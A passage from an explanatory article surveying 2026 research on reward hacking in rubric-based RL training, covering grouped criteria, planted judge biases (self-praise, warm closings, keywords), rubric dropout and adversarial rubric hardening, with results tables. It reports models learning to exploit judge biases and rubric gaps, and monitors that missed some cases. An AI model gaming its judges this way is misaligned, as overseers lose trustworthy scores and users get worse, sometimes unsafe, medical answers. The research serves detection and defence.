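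Their remedy groups related criteria and gives credit only if an answer meets the whole group, much like the gates described earlier. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time. If the criteria are added up, improving any of them by ten percentage points earns the same reward. With grouping, and assuming independence, improving the hard criterion is worth 4.5 times as much as improving an easy one:

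(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.2) = 4.5

Grouping the existing criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the main-decision criteria. The full method also gives each group a condition that makes it fail, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

The problem also depended on the subject. Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, but both almost always preferred the trained one in creative and other writing. Training against a rubric can therefore improve answers, at least as rated by AI judges, even when the rubric scores are simply added.

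### Timing the discovery of a planted bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows all the judge's biases in advance, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a bias themselves. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the ordinary rubric score:

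reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

The four features were certain words or phrases, a warm closing tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on medicine, for a total of eight runs. They counted a bias as discovered once the bonus clearly raised the average reward and the feature was common in the highest-scoring answers.

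The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The last column describes the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun:

| Task | Planted feature | Discovery (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Medicine | Warm closing tone | 68 | 1.02 |
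| Medicine | Certain phrases | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio shows whether a feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. Suppose 20 of 100 good answers end with "feel free to ask", and 10 of 100 poor ones do. The odds are 20/80 among good answers and 10/90 among poor ones, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor answers.

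In both sets of tasks, discovery came earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training loop. If a phrase tends to appear in good answers, rewarding those answers also makes the phrase more common, which gives the bonus more chances to take effect. If self-praise appears mostly in poor answers, the ordinary score makes it rarer while the bonus makes it more common, so it takes much longer to spread.

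The explanation goes further than the data. Even the highest ratios were close to 1, so no feature in the experiment was strongly linked to good answers. The experiment mainly shows that a model is slow to find biases that accompany poor ones. How often a feature appears at the start may also matter, and the researchers suggest that rarity prevented exploitation in the other two runs. A larger bonus also speeds up discovery. When it was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, the model found the phrases in medicine at step 70 instead of step 133.

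Once the model had found a feature, the feature usually spread quickly. The three-part format was the exception, probably because it was hard to produce. When told to use it, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Exploiting a bias could leave the model worse than before training. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

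The known dates also made it possible to test ways to detect reward hacking. An AI agent compared answers from different stages of training and, without knowing the planted feature, dated its discovery to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors looked at fixed samples from each stage separately, and each missed three of the six cases. The pattern is visible only across many answers, as with the memorized connectors at Brooklyn College.

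### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make shortcuts less reliable by removing a random part of the rubric each time they calculated rewards. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the answers could still be compared fairly. They tested the finished model with the full rubric.

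Removing criteria at random leaves the relative size of the rewards about the same on average, but it makes some advantages less reliable than others. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, an answer that beats the others on only one criterion loses its whole lead half the time. An answer that beats them on ten criteria loses its whole lead only about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than a single trick. The researchers present this as a motivating intuition rather than a proven mechanism.

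They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the much more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. Without dropout, the largest model's score from the reference judge on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. These are the reference judge's scores for the largest model:

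| | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% removed | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. Even with half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16 points from its peak. A developer who could use a reference judge during training might gain more by stopping at the peak than by using dropout. Removing too many criteria also does harm. With about 60% of them gone, the late score in medicine was 27.7, slightly worse than with the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything important.

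The gains in medicine are also uncertain, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. The largest gain there was 3.0 points, for the model with 4 billion parameters (26.2 against 23.2). They repeated only that setting, and the second run scored 23.1, which is no gain. The gain of 7.0 points in science is harder to attribute to chance, but it also comes from a single run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. In one medical rubric, for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common toddler injury, three criteria say in different words that the injury becomes rare after about age five. If each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 87.5% of the time, so a sentence making that point usually still earns credit. Yang and colleagues tested a version that removes similar criteria together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary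 dropout across the three model sizes and two subjects, and both of its runs in the repeated setting beat the full rubric.

The same rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A judge that applied these criteria perfectly would work much like Edgenuity's keyword software. Dropout makes such criteria count less often but doesn't correct them.

### Attacking the rubric before training

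Another remedy is to look for a rubric's gaps before a model can exploit them. Rubrics written by language models often have such gaps. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, had 11 models write rubrics for 150 questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. Another model then wrote an answer designed to exploit each rubric. An unsupported answer scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. The rate also depends on how one checks for unsupported claims. On one set of 45 rubrics and answers, changing only the checker raised the rate from 33% to 76%.

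RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe, turns this kind of attack into a way of improving the rubric. It repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

1. A language model writes a flawed answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion.
2. One judge checks that the answer really gets full marks, and another checks that the flaw is serious.
3. The system revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
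4. It keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the answer got full marks until the system added a check on the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when it only described possible flaws, without writing an answer to prove them. In the benchmarks where the researchers report the number of criteria, it hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

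They then trained three small models with rubrics from RubricArmor and four other methods. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though sometimes by a very small margin. On one test that corrects for length, Qwen3-4B won 42.4% of comparisons after training with RubricArmor, 42.2% with the best alternative and 40.0% before training.

RubricArmor also came first on every measure that controls for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since making answers longer or more heavily formatted is a common way to exploit a judge. A direct test would compare the scores of the training judge and a reference judge throughout training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, to see whether the scores still diverge.
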